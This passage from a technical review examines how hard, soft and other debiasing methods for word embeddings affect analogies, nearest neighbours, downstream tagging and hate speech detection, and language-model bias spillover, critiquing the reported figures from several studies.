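Later tests on GloVe gave similar results. In *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019), accuracy on a mixed set of analogies was 70.3% with the original vectors and 70.7% after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained from the start to keep gender in one coordinate, scored 68.6%.

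Bolukbasi and colleagues also used the vectors to generate analogies for "she" and "he", and ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150. A majority of the workers considered 19% of the analogies stereotypical before debiasing and 6% after hard debiasing. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". The number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same.

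A study by staff of the UK's financial regulator found nearly the opposite. Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, hard-debiased six sets of vectors for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background, one after another. They then posed 95 analogies, such as "rich is to invest as poor is to", and judged the answers themselves:

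| Vectors | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Biased answers before | Biased answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 33 | 66 | 17 | 33 |
| word2vec | 22 | 51 | 19 | 30 |
| spaCy | 26 | 53 | 24 | 37 |

Six rounds of editing disturb the vectors more than one round does. But the choice of questions probably matters more, because every analogy question used a pair such as "man" and "woman" or "rich" and "poor", and most of these pairs had helped define the bias directions. Many questions got the same answer. With the debiased spaCy vectors, the answer to ten of the fifteen questions about rich and poor was "unemployed", and with GPT-2's vectors, the answer to every question about men and women was "uncle".

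The geometry of hard debiasing can explain this. After equalizing, "rich" and "poor" differ only along the bias direction g, by 2s, where s is the size of each word's component along g. Neutralizing removes the component of "invest" along g. So invest − rich + poor equals the vector for "invest" plus a vector of length 2s pointing towards the "poor" end of g. This adds 2s² to the dot product with a defining word that has a component of size s at that end. It doesn't change the dot product with neutralized words, because they have no component along g.

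If the two words in a pair had a similarity of c before debiasing, and their average had no bias component, the bonus 2s² equals 1 − c. If "he" and "she" had a similarity of 0.6, the bonus is 0.4. For a pair with a similarity of 0.4, it is 0.6. With the larger bonus, a defining word with a similarity of 0.1 to "invest" would score higher than a neutral word with a similarity of 0.65. The lists of defining words that Dwyer and colleagues used include "unemployed" and "uncle".

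In an analogy between "he" and "she", "physician" can still be the top answer for "doctor" because the two words are near-synonyms and "he" and "she" have similar vectors. Hard debiasing therefore leaves ordinary analogies unchanged but can spoil those that contrast two groups, which users concerned about bias are most likely to try.

### Which neighbours survive

The third test lists a word's nearest neighbours before and after debiasing. Several papers on newer methods do this for random words from GloVe. In *Shielded Representations* (2023), 28 of the 30 neighbours listed for ten words stayed the same, and "scripts" replaced "instructions" among the neighbours of "commands". *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) likewise reports little to no difference after removing gender.

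Removing more directions from an embedding changes more of its words' nearest neighbours. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares removing a single direction with INLP, which removes many directions in turn. Across twelve of its forty random words, the single projection replaced 2 of 36 neighbours and INLP replaced 15. But several replacements look harmless or better. For example, "couch" lost "sitting" and "bed" and gained "couches" and "loveseat". The number of neighbours replaced measures how much changed, so someone still has to read the list to judge whether the change is a loss.

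Random words are also an easy test. Few of them lean strongly towards a gender, so few should move.

Kresin and colleagues tested neighbours more systematically in June 2026, on GloVe, word2vec and FastText. Besides removing the components of the gender-pair differences one at a time, they removed them cumulatively, starting with the first, then the first two, and so on. The first component held about 48% of the variance in those differences, the first five nearly 80%, and the first ten more than 93%. They tracked four quantities:

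- direct bias, the average size of neutral words' components along the gender direction;
- WEAT;
- displacement, the average distance ‖v − v'‖ between a word's old and new vectors;
- neighbour stability, the share of nearest neighbours that a word keeps.

Direct bias fell almost to zero when the first component was removed and stayed there as more were removed. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again. Displacement grew with every component removed, and neighbour stability declined overall. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between reducing bias and preserving meaning.

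Two of these results follow almost directly from the definitions. Removing a direction leaves every word with a component of zero along it, so direct bias measured along that direction has to vanish. Displacement has to grow because the vector that moves a word is the sum of the components removed from it:

‖v − v'‖ = √((v · u_1)² + … + (v · u_k)²)

Removing more components can never reduce a word's displacement. When only one is removed, the displacement is the size of v · u_1, which is how the study defines a word's direct bias. For neutral words, the displacement from the first step therefore equals the direct bias it removes.

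The study's main curves normalize each quantity to a common range, and the text gives no absolute values for displacement or stability. A steep fall could therefore mean that shared neighbours dropped from 99% to 95% or from 90% to 40%. Readers could recover the absolute values using the public code.

Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average gender component of 0.08 for occupation words, so removing that component moves a vector of length 1 by about 0.08 and turns it by less than 5 degrees. Removing ten random directions from a 300-dimensional vector would move it by about √(10/300) = 0.18 and turn it by about 10 degrees. Both turns are small, but components along the directions that debiasing removes may be larger than those along random directions, especially in GloVe, where much of the vocabulary shares some directions.

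Neighbour stability is harder to estimate because it depends on how crowded the neighbourhood is. If a word's tenth and eleventh neighbours have similarities of 0.510 and 0.509, a change of 0.002 can swap them and reduce the top-ten overlap to 90%, even though the similarities have barely changed. Neighbour overlap can therefore exaggerate local changes, which similarity benchmarks tend to understate.

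Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, removed directions for warmth and competence, two dimensions along which people stereotype groups, from vectors that combine gender and race. The methods that changed words' nearest neighbours least tended to improve performance on analogies less, and stronger projections could improve it while changing the neighbours more.

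The lack of an equalizing step partly explains WEAT's irregular response in Kresin and colleagues' study. After their procedure removes the first component, "he" and "she" still differ in the directions that hold the other 52% of the variance. Full hard debiasing removes those differences too. Dwyer and colleagues tested the association of gender with work and family using words that the method had equalized, and the score on word2vec went from −0.57 to −0.01. Such a result is almost guaranteed for equalized words and is weak evidence about gendered words that the method did not equalize.

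### The bias that survives with the neighbours

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested what bias remains among neutral words after debiasing. Their main observation is that "most word pairs maintain their previous similarity". This agrees with the benchmark scores above, but they treat it as a failure because if "nurse" was close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" since all three lean female, and the three stay close, the stereotype is still in the vectors.

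Gonen and Goldberg ran three tests on hard-debiased Google News vectors and on GN-GloVe. They clustered the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning neutral words, as judged by the original vectors, a test that Wang and colleagues later reused. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested whether it could predict the former lean of 4,000 others. Finally, they counted how many of each word's neighbours had leaned male and correlated that number with the word's own former lean.

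| Test | Google News, original | Hard-debiased | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match former lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts former lean | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours' lean | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Same correlation, occupations only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Chance would give about 50% in the first two rows. Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEAT tests with first names such as "Amy" and "John" in place of words like "she", which the debiasing methods handle well. In the hard-debiased vectors, female names were still associated with family and male names with careers, and this result was highly significant. So was the association of female names with the arts rather than mathematics. Their association with the arts rather than science was only just significant (p = 0.047).

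Dwyer and colleagues repeated the classifier test after their six rounds of hard debiasing. The classifier predicted which gender GloVe words had leaned toward before debiasing with 92% accuracy, and its accuracy stayed above 77% for every characteristic and every set of vectors.

The geometry makes these results unsurprising, because "nurse" and "receptionist" keep whatever they share in the 299 directions that hard debiasing leaves alone.

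All tests of preserved meaning share a problem, which is that a debiasing method that changed nothing would score 100% on neighbour stability and keep every stereotype. The correlation of 0.686 means that hard debiasing left the neighbourhoods largely as they were, which Kresin and colleagues would count in the method's favour and Gonen and Goldberg count against it. After gender removal in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, the nearest neighbours of "ruth" are still "helen", "esther" and "margaret". These are good matches for a list of similar names, but they also show that the name's gender can still be inferred from its vector.

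How serious the problem is depends on why the words cluster. The most female-leaning words in the Google News vectors include "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning include "rookie", "burly" and "training camp". Any good set of vectors would separate clothing and childcare from sport, whether or not it carried a stereotype. Some of the words are also gendered by definition and count as neutral only because of how Bolukbasi and colleagues drew up their lists. The 92.5% figure therefore partly measures topic. A fairer test would compare words within one topic, such as male- and female-leaning occupations in the same industry.

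Gonen and Goldberg could reply that it makes little difference in practice whether words cluster by gender or by topic. A program that screens job applications and has learned to prefer words typical of men's CVs will favour men either way. This is a good argument about systems that make decisions about people, but a weaker one about a system that sorts news, where a link between "rookie" and "training camp" is harmless and useful.

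Wang and colleagues tried to remove the clusters with Double-Hard Debias, which also corrects for word frequency. They report that it lowered the match for 500 male-leaning and 500 female-leaning words to 55.5%, close to chance. A form of hard debiasing gave 62.1% on the same GloVe vectors, compared with the 92.5% that Gonen and Goldberg found with Google News, so the result depends heavily on the vectors. The 55.5% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues chose which direction to remove by how far it lowered this same clustering score. Clustering is a lenient test too, because it detects only the largest division among the words. A classifier can still easily find gender when it is no longer the largest division.

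*Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (2021) reports that, on a small dataset, training against an opposing model mixed the clusters more thoroughly than a linear edit did. Less clustering is an improvement only if the words keep the neighbours they should have.

*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) takes a more direct approach. It separates a word's neighbours that are close because of gender bias, which should fall in the ranking, from all others, which should keep their places. Its debiasing method, designed to achieve both, mostly did so on the words it examined. Sorting the neighbours requires judgement, however. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) counts "schoolteacher" as a trace of bias left around "nurse" after hard debiasing. But teaching and nursing are both caring jobs, often in the public sector, and people might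 well rate the two words as similar. The 2020 paper had the same difficulty with "socialite". It had classed "heiress" and "businesswoman" as biased neighbours, but they stayed close after debiasing because much of the meaning of "socialite" depends on them.

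## Effects on systems that use debiased vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that applications could use their debiased vectors without amplifying gender bias, but their tests covered only word similarity and analogies. Most systems feed the vectors into another program, such as one that finds names in news stories or flags abusive posts. Changing a vector does harm there only if the program then makes more mistakes or treats people less fairly.

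### Tagging words and finding names

Manzini and colleagues tested their debiased Reddit vectors on three tasks from CoNLL 2003, a benchmark for language systems, using only sentences with at least one word that debiasing had affected. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, named-entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations, and chunking groups words into phrases. Each task is scored with F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and cannot exceed 1.

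They also compared two ways of installing the new vectors. One swaps them into a system trained on the old ones, and the other retrains the system. Tagging suffered in nearly every case:

| Change in tagging F1 | Hard, swapped in | Hard, retrained | Soft, swapped in | Soft, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.0098 | −0.0137 | −0.0102 | +0.0018 |
| Race | −0.0117 | −0.0165 | −0.0107 | −0.0012 |
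| Religion | −0.0345 | −0.0344 | −0.0242 | −0.0098 |

Manzini and colleagues call the changes minor and doubt that many are statistically significant, but the 0.0345 fall in F1 for religion isn't small. If F1 is roughly the share of words tagged correctly, mistakes rose from 3.4% of words to 6.8%, or about one extra mistake per 30 words. However, few news sentences contain any of the 26 words on the religion lists. If debiasing changed only those words, the estimate may rest on a small sample, and F1 over all sentences would hardly change.

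Reported F1 for named-entity recognition rose slightly after hard debiasing, by 0.0045 for gender, 0.0051 for race and 0.0103 for religion. The religion figure can't be right, because it would raise F1 from 0.9971 to 1.0074, and F1 can't exceed 1. The reported gains are also identical to the last digit whether or not the system was retrained, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. For both reasons, the gains are poor evidence that debiasing helps.

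*Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* repeated the three tasks with vectors trained on the same Reddit corpus and debiased for religion, race and gender in turn. Name recognition fell by 0.01 and tagging rose by 0.01, the reverse of the earlier pattern, but neither change was significant. Together, the two studies suggest that the direction of such small changes is mostly noise.

The gap between soft and hard debiasing after retraining may be real, however, because there is a mathematical reason to expect it. A neural network typically begins by multiplying each word vector x by a matrix of learned weights, M. Soft debiasing replaces x with Tx. If T has an inverse, retraining can arrive at the weights MT⁻¹, and

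(MT⁻¹)(Tx) = Mx

so the network can get back what it had before, apart from the effect of rescaling the vectors to length 1. Hard debiasing deletes a component from the neutral words, and no matrix can rebuild a component that is now zero for all of them. In the table, retraining recovers most of the tagging loss from soft debiasing and none of the loss from hard debiasing, except for a negligible 0.0001 for religion.

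The same algebra gives reason to doubt that soft debiasing removes bias, because a network that can recover its lost tagging ability can also recover the stereotype.

### Hate speech detection: the vectors

Social groups matter little in tagging but a great deal in hate speech detection, where a system can wrongly flag harmless posts by members of a group or miss abuse aimed at them. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) call the first problem author bias and the second target bias in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*.

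They took word2vec, FastText and GloVe vectors of 300 numbers each and applied hard and soft debiasing for gender and for race. They removed three bias directions, except in soft debiasing of GloVe, where three gave poor results and they used one. (They describe the GloVe vectors as trained on tweets, but the file they link to is the version trained on Wikipedia and news.)

They scored the vectors with MAC and Bias Analogy (BA), a measure that compares differences such as "he" − "doctor" and "she" − "nurse". A higher BA is supposed to mean stronger stereotypes, with 0 meaning none. Each cell below gives the original score, then the scores after hard and soft debiasing.

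| Vectors | MAC, gender | MAC, race | BA, gender | BA, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.813 / 0.823 / 0.896 | 0.946 / 0.945 / 0.964 | 0.147 / 0.139 / 0.212 | 0.493 / 0.440 / 0.509 |
| FastText | 0.592 / 0.767 / 0.695 | 0.725 / 0.724 / 0.837 | 0.532 / 0.220 / 0.220 | 0.557 / 0.456 / 0.365 |
| GloVe | 0.803 / 0.840 / 0.817 | 0.911 / 0.913 / 0.958 | 0.095 / 0.099 / 0.122 | 0.402 / 0.291 / 0.218 |

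Sun and colleagues conclude that hard debiasing weakens stereotyped analogies but tightens the links between identity words and neutral words, especially for race, and that soft debiasing does the opposite. The table supports only part of this. Hard debiasing lowered BA in five of six cases, but MAC fell, indicating tighter links, in only two, by 0.001, and rose in the other four. Soft debiasing raised MAC in all six cases, but it raised BA in three and lowered it in three.

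BA also has a flaw that could produce some of these rises by itself. Suppose that "he" and "she" have a similarity of 0.6, "doctor" and "nurse" have 0.3, and each pronoun has exactly 0.1 with each occupation. There is no stereotype here at all, yet the similarity between the two differences is

(0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1) / 1.8 = 0.39

Soft debiasing makes the two pronouns more similar. If their similarity rises to 0.716, as in the earlier example, BA rises to 0.45 even though there is still no stereotype. The increase from 0.147 to 0.212 for word2vec may therefore come from the pronouns becoming more similar.

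The MAC scores have a different problem, because they partly measure changes to neutral words. According to the appendix, the six words for gender are "chair", "house", "supervisor", "secretary", "loud" and "weak", and the list for race also includes "chair" and "house". Both of these could serve as control words, yet they make up a third of the gender score. Moving them away from "she" and "he" improves that score, but a control-word test would count it as a side effect.

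Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore found in 2023 that projection methods can reduce one bias and increase another. Sun and colleagues connect their result to this finding and say that reducing the negative connotations of identity words could strengthen stereotypes. Their own scores partly fit this explanation. FastText scored worst on MAC and BA but had the weakest link between gender words and positive or negative words, while GloVe, which did well on gender BA, had the strongest.

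### Hate speech detection: the classifier

Sun and colleagues then trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a post word by word, on each set of vectors. They froze the vectors, so training changed only the rest of the network. One dataset, MTC-E, has 83,077 tweets labelled with the author's gender and race. The other, SBIC, has 44,671 posts labelled with the group under attack, and much of its hate is implicit.

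Overall accuracy hardly changed. For the hateful class, F1 before debiasing and the range over the four debiased versions (hard and soft, gender and race) were:

| Vectors | MTC-E, original | MTC-E, debiased | SBIC, original | SBIC, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.738 | 0.732–0.743 | 0.880 | 0.864–0.869 |
| FastText | 0.738 | 0.732–0.747 | 0.874 | 0.873–0.878 |
| GloVe | 0.739 | 0.735–0.738 | 0.887 | 0.864–0.874 |

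The researchers describe the changes in F1 as not significant, but all eight debiased versions of word2vec and GloVe scored lower on SBIC than the original vectors, by 1.1 to 2.3 points. The eight versions are compared with only two baselines, so one lucky training run for each original would be enough to create this pattern. The researchers' explanation is that implicit hate depends more on context, and debiasing removes some of that context.

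Debiasing had no clear effect on author bias. Before debiasing, most systems were no more likely to flag harmless posts by women or non-white authors than those by men or white authors, so there was little bias to correct. According to the text, hard debiasing reduced false alarms on women's posts, but the printed coefficients rose for word2vec and FastText. The change closest to statistical significance was an increase in false alarms on women's posts after soft debiasing of FastText (p = 0.07).

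The researchers report only two significant effects of debiasing, both on target bias. The original word2vec system missed less hate against women than against men. Hard debiasing (p = 0.041) and soft debiasing (p = 0.042) each made the system miss more hate against women. If the printed coefficients are changes from the original system, the odds of missing hate against women rose from 0.66 times the odds for men to about 1.3 times. The gap between women and men after debiasing was not significant.

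Two p-values just above 0.04 are not strong evidence. Three sets of vectors, two methods and three target groups (women, Black people and Asian people) make 18 tests, and about one in twenty would fall below 0.05 by chance. The race comparison also has only 660 labels for White targets, against 38,880 for Black ones. The finding about women has some outside support. Sun and colleagues note that Park and colleagues found in 2018 that debiased word2vec increased gender bias unless they also added balanced training data.

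The researchers also tested whether better scores for the vectors were associated with better classification. Higher MAC was associated with fewer false alarms and more missed hate speech on both datasets. Fairer sentiment scores followed the same pattern on MTC-E but were associated with more false alarms on SBIC. The paper is inconsistent about significance, reporting no significant association for MTC-E in one paragraph and significant associations for both datasets in the next.

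Misses rose more for some groups than for others. As MAC and BA improved, the systems missed less hate against Asian and Black people relative to hate against White people, and a fairer sentiment score went with relatively fewer misses for women. A moderator might accept a few more misses overall in exchange for a smaller gap between groups, but the word2vec result shows that debiasing a set of vectors doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

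The debiased systems were better at detecting some offensive posts. The score for a New Year greeting whose joke relies on the stereotype of Asian people as bad drivers rose from 0.10 to 0.62. The researchers picked these examples from the posts that moved most towards "offensive", so they don't show how common such gains are. To detect the joke, the classifier has to connect the holiday with the stereotype, so a method that removes every trace of the stereotype could make such posts harder to catch.

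### Do bias scores predict biased behaviour?

Researchers often debias vectors on the assumption that a lower bias score will make the systems using them fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made word2vec and FastText vectors more or less biased, then measured the vectors' WEAT scores and the gap in each system's performance between groups. The tasks were matching English pronouns to the nouns they refer to and detecting hate speech in English and Spanish.

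WEAT and application bias had no consistent relationship across the conditions. They had a moderate positive correlation for pronouns with word2vec, but not with FastText. For hate speech in English, they had no overall relationship, and for gender bias in Spanish, the relationship was negative with FastText. The choice of vectors alone also made a large difference. Before any adjustment, the English system's precision was 10 points higher on hate against men than on hate against women with FastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

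FastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, so "childish" shares pieces with "child". Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that this makes FastText's response to debiasing hard to predict. Changing the training text for one word can, as a side effect, also change the vectors of words with similar spellings.

They left out hard debiasing because it keeps words' neighbourhoods largely intact, so they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing how systems behave. The pronoun results of Wang and colleagues are evidence against this, because hard debiasing alone narrowed their system's gender gap by about a third.

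Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, argue that the earlier study's two tests measured different biases. Its WEAT word lists covered careers, science and the arts, whereas the pronoun test, WinoBias, covers occupations such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao repeated the comparison on 45 sets of vectors of varying bias, using WEAT lists drawn from the WinoBias data. WEAT scores correlated with the pronoun gap at 0.83 to 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard lists.

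Matching the word lists did not help for hate speech, where correlations with WEAT ranged from −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word alone doesn't make a tweet hate speech, whereas a WinoBias sentence depends on one occupation and one pronoun. Even where the correlation was strong, vectors with a WEAT score of 0 left an F1 gap of about 0.1.

This makes it harder to accept Sun and colleagues' claim that vector scores predict bias in hate speech detection. Their fifteen sets of vectors came from three sources: FastText, GloVe and word2vec. The gender MAC of the original vectors already ranged from 0.592 to 0.813, a larger difference than most debiasing produced, so their correlations may partly reflect differences between the sources.

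Debiasing also had a weak effect on toxicity classification. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* summed the gaps between each group's error rates and the overall rate in a large set of online comments. Before debiasing, the total was 1.27 for gender, 0.64 for race and 0.37 for religion. Debiasing for all three in sequence changed these totals by −0.04, +0.04 and +0.05, respectively. None of the study's five methods changed any total by more than 0.05, although for religion an increase of 0.05 is about 14%.

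### Spillover in language models

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether reducing one bias in a language model shifts others. They tried four methods on ten models of one to seven billion parameters. Two of the methods, which are based directly on hard debiasing, find a bias direction from pairs such as "He is" and "She is" and subtract it from the numbers a model computes internally, either in one late layer or in the last five.

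Each experiment targeted one bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four with StereoSet. This benchmark checks whether a model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than an anti-stereotyped one, and whether it prefers either to an irrelevant sentence. The combined score is

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

where LMS is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant sentence and SS is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72.

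The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of experiments, while scores for other biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements. Subtracting the bias direction in one layer reduced the targeted stereotype score in only 35% of runs, and subtracting it in five layers reduced the score in 42.5%.

The comparison between 20.6% and 31.5% is weaker evidence against the projection methods than it looks, because it sets improvements against deteriorations. Judging the balance would require the rate at which untargeted scores improved. ICAT also falls when a model becomes less coherent, so a lower score for religion needn't mean more religious stereotyping. The religion part of the benchmark has only 78 items, so at an LMS of 90, switching between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choice on a single item moves the score by 2.3 points. Removing a random direction from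 the same layers would show how much of the damage is specific to removing the bias direction.

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models on questions about gender from BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, and then tested them on the other groups. The spillover was mostly beneficial, and accuracy rose for every group in every model. But on questions without enough information to answer, where "unknown" is always correct, accuracy fell for physical appearance in all three models (p < 0.001) and for sexual orientation and disability in one.

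A model that stops answering "unknown" must choose one of the people, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether it chooses the stereotyped one. Some of the overall gains also come from better formatting, as the share of Mistral 7B's answers that followed the required format rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the group.

*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that debiasing only for gender and race also improved scores for religion, nationality, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. TinyBERT, a small model, preferred stereotypes in 58% of cases before debiasing and 46% after, overshooting the ideal of 50%.

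In language models, debiasing for one identity can evidently either reduce or increase bias against others. For fixed word vectors, debiasing for one identity alone barely changed the MAC scores of the others, so there is no evidence of spillover as large as in language models. Most of the methods used on language models change far more than a table of vectors, so their results don't necessarily apply to fixed vectors.

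### Which uses depend on exact similarities

Some systems compare word vectors directly, with no training step between the vectors and the result. Search engines that rank documents by similarity work this way, as do programs that match CVs to job advertisements. Here debiasing has an exact benefit. Suppose that two 100-word CVs are identical except that one uses "he" four times and the other "she", and that a program represents each CV by the average of its word vectors. If "programmer" is 0.1 closer to "he" than to "she" and the average vector has a length of 0.4, the first CV scores higher by about

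(4/100) × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.01

A search system that uses word embeddings to rank CVs for the query "programmer" could place a CV containing "he" above an otherwise identical one containing "she", because the original vector for "programmer" is closer to "he". Hard debiasing eliminates this difference by removing the gender component from "programmer" and equalizing the pronouns. The ranking can still differ if the CVs contain first names, since names such as "Amy" and "John" keep some of their associations after hard debiasing.

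Debiasing also directly affects systems that rank results by vector similarity. Any shift in similarity changes a score, and a shift of a few thousandths can reorder two nearly tied results. Whether the new order is worse depends on the query, and similarity benchmarks are too coarse to show it.

Debiased vectors are unsuitable for measuring stereotypes in text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against relying on WEAT to judge systems, but they still consider it a good descriptive tool for social science and for studying bias in human writing. A historian who ran WEAT on hard-debiased vectors would find almost no link between gender and careers in any period, because equalizing had removed it.

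Systems that train on debiased vectors can compensate for some of the changes, as the tagging results suggest, but they can also exploit any remaining bias. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) tests debiased vectors in a classifier that predicts people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies. About 93% of the dietitians are of one gender, so clues to gender help the classifier on average but mislead it about the other 7%. Training rewards the classifier for finding those clues in any direction of the vector space that debiasing left unchanged. If training can also update the vectors, it can even restore the removed component, so it matters that Sun and colleagues froze them.

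Swapping debiased vectors into a system without retraining it is the riskiest option for accuracy, because the system's other weights still suit the old vectors. The risk depends on which vectors the method edits. If hard debiasing changes only the listed words, a tagger or hate speech detector receives the same vectors as before for a sentence about clocks that contains no listed word. Its output for that sentence therefore stays the same, even though the similarity of "clock" to "muslim" has changed.

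A shift in a control word's similarity directly measures the change for a search engine. For a classifier, the relevant measure is instead how far its input vectors have moved. Soft debiasing moves all of them, but retraining the classifier can largely reverse this kind of change.

All of this is inference from geometry, because no study has linked the shifts in control words that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak measured to errors in a task. Manzini and colleagues came closest by testing only sentences with affected words, but they didn't record how far each word had moved. A direct test would group sentences by how far debiasing moved their words, compare each group's errors before and after debiasing, and repeat the comparison after removing the same number of random directions instead. For search, the test would also need people to judge the results whose ranking changed.

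## Methods that try to leave other words unchanged

Researchers have tried to make debiasing more selective by treating classes of words differently, removing only part of the bias component, and changing the geometry of the edit. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak measured distances to separate lists of neutral and human-attribute words, but none of the studies that introduced these methods did, so evidence about such words has to come from the other tests in each study.

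### Different treatment for different words

Hard debiasing classifies words as neutral or gender-specific. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* uses four classes. Feminine and masculine words should keep their gender, while neutral and stereotyped words should have none. Kaneko and Bollegala took 223 feminine words, 223 masculine words and 166 stereotyped professions from earlier lists. Two annotators picked 1,031 neutral words from the 3,000 most frequent English words.

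A small neural network, the encoder, then turns every old vector into a new one. Training minimizes

L = λ_f L_f + λ_m L_m + λ_g L_g + λ_r L_r

L_f and L_m increase when the new vectors of feminine and masculine words become hard to recognize as feminine or masculine. L_g increases with any overlap between the gender direction and the vectors of neutral or stereotyped words. L_r is the squared error of a second network that reconstructs each old vector from the new one. Kaneko and Bollegala set the weights of the first three terms to 0.0001 and λ_r, the weight of L_r, to 1.

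The term L_g applies to both neutral and stereotyped words, so the objective pushes "clock" towards zero gender just as it pushes "nurse". L_r rewards new vectors from which the old ones can be recovered, but this does not guarantee that the similarities between words are preserved. If the second network rebuilt the old "nurse" vector perfectly, the new vector would still contain the stereotype.

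To separate the effect of debiasing from that of the network, Kaneko and Bollegala also trained a version with no gender terms:

| Test | GloVe | Network only | Gender-preserving | Hard-debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WS | 61.6 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| MEN | 73.0 | 71.9 | 70.8 | 72.8 |
| Rare words | 37.3 | 35.7 | 34.7 | 37.4 |
| Analogies | 70.3 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 70.7 |

On MEN and the rare-words benchmark, half or more of the drop in score comes simply from passing the vectors through a network. The gender-preserving vectors scored below the hard-debiased ones on all six similarity benchmarks in the study, so the method that protects gendered meaning disturbed general meaning slightly more than hard debiasing did.

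The gain appears in a test that involves choosing which of four word pairs best matches "he" and "she". The right answer is a pair such as waiter/waitress, and the wrong ones include doctor/nurse. On 40 questions with gendered pairs not used in training, GloVe got 57.5% right, the gender-preserving vectors 65% and the hard-debiased vectors 25%. The gender-preserving vectors beat the hard-debiased ones by a wide margin but GloVe by only three questions, and all 40 questions draw on just two gendered pairs.

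Kaneko and Bollegala plotted neutral words' similarity to the he–she direction and report that their method left it almost unchanged, while hard debiasing shrank it. The plot doesn't show how close neutral words are to individual protected words or to one another, and the study has no list of words like "dinner".

*Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, by the same two researchers, uses no lists of biased words. The method assumes that dictionary definitions are impartial. For each word, it combines the vectors of the words in its WordNet definition into one definition vector. It then trains an encoder to produce a new vector from which both the old vector and the definition vector can be rebuilt. The new vector must also be at right angles to the part of the old vector that points away from the definition.

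The method therefore has no concept of a neutral word. Anything that the training text reveals about clocks and the definition leaves out is a candidate for removal. The resulting changes can be large. With GloVe, agreement with human ratings on MEN rose from 67.7 to 76.7. Scores on analogies fell by 0.3 to 3.4 points for word2vec and fastText and rose slightly for GloVe. (The printed scores for rare words are identical to those for RG, apparently by mistake, so the improvement there is unconfirmed.)

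Two of the study's WEAT tests measure harmless associations, namely whether flowers are more pleasant than insects and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons, so they serve as unintended controls. The scores fell in five of six cases, for example from 1.56 to 1.34 for instruments with fastText. Kaneko and Bollegala count these falls as successful debiasing, but they are side effects if the goal is to keep ordinary meaning. In a comparison on another set of GloVe vectors, the flower score was 0.89 before debiasing, 0.74 after the dictionary method and 0.97 after hard debiasing for gender.

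Two gender biases grew in the first set of GloVe vectors. The score for mathematics against art rose from 0.43 to 0.82, and the score for science against art rose from 1.21 to 1.44. Dictionary definitions can also be biased. WordNet defines "homemaker" as a wife whose husband earns the family income, which may be why the word stayed associated with women.

### Removing less of the bias component

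Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, also dropped the word lists, but did so to make the method simpler. Their linear projection applies the neutralizing step of hard debiasing to every word in the vocabulary, including "she" and "he", removing each word's component along the bias direction v. It has no equalizing step. If "she" and "he" start with a similarity of 0.6 and components of +0.3 and −0.3 along v, projection raises their similarity to 0.76. Dev and Phillips expect such pairs to become near-synonyms.

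They report that hard debiasing lowers similarity scores far more than projection does. On WS, the original GloVe vectors scored 0.637, the projected ones 0.627 and the hard-debiased ones 0.537. But the hard debiasing figures on all three quality benchmarks (0.537, 0.314 and 0.561) are identical to those in the same table for a method that swaps 75% of the gendered words in the training text. This looks like a copying error. Kaneko and Bollegala found no such loss, and neither did Bolukbasi and colleagues.

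Partial projection returns some of the deleted component. Write β for a word's component along v, and η for the length of the rest of its vector. In one of three versions that Dev and Phillips tried, the word keeps the fraction

f(η) = exp(−η²/σ²)

of β, with σ set to 1. They wanted to spare words that have a gender component only because their vectors are long. As printed, however, the formula keeps less of the component as η grows, which is the reverse of that aim.

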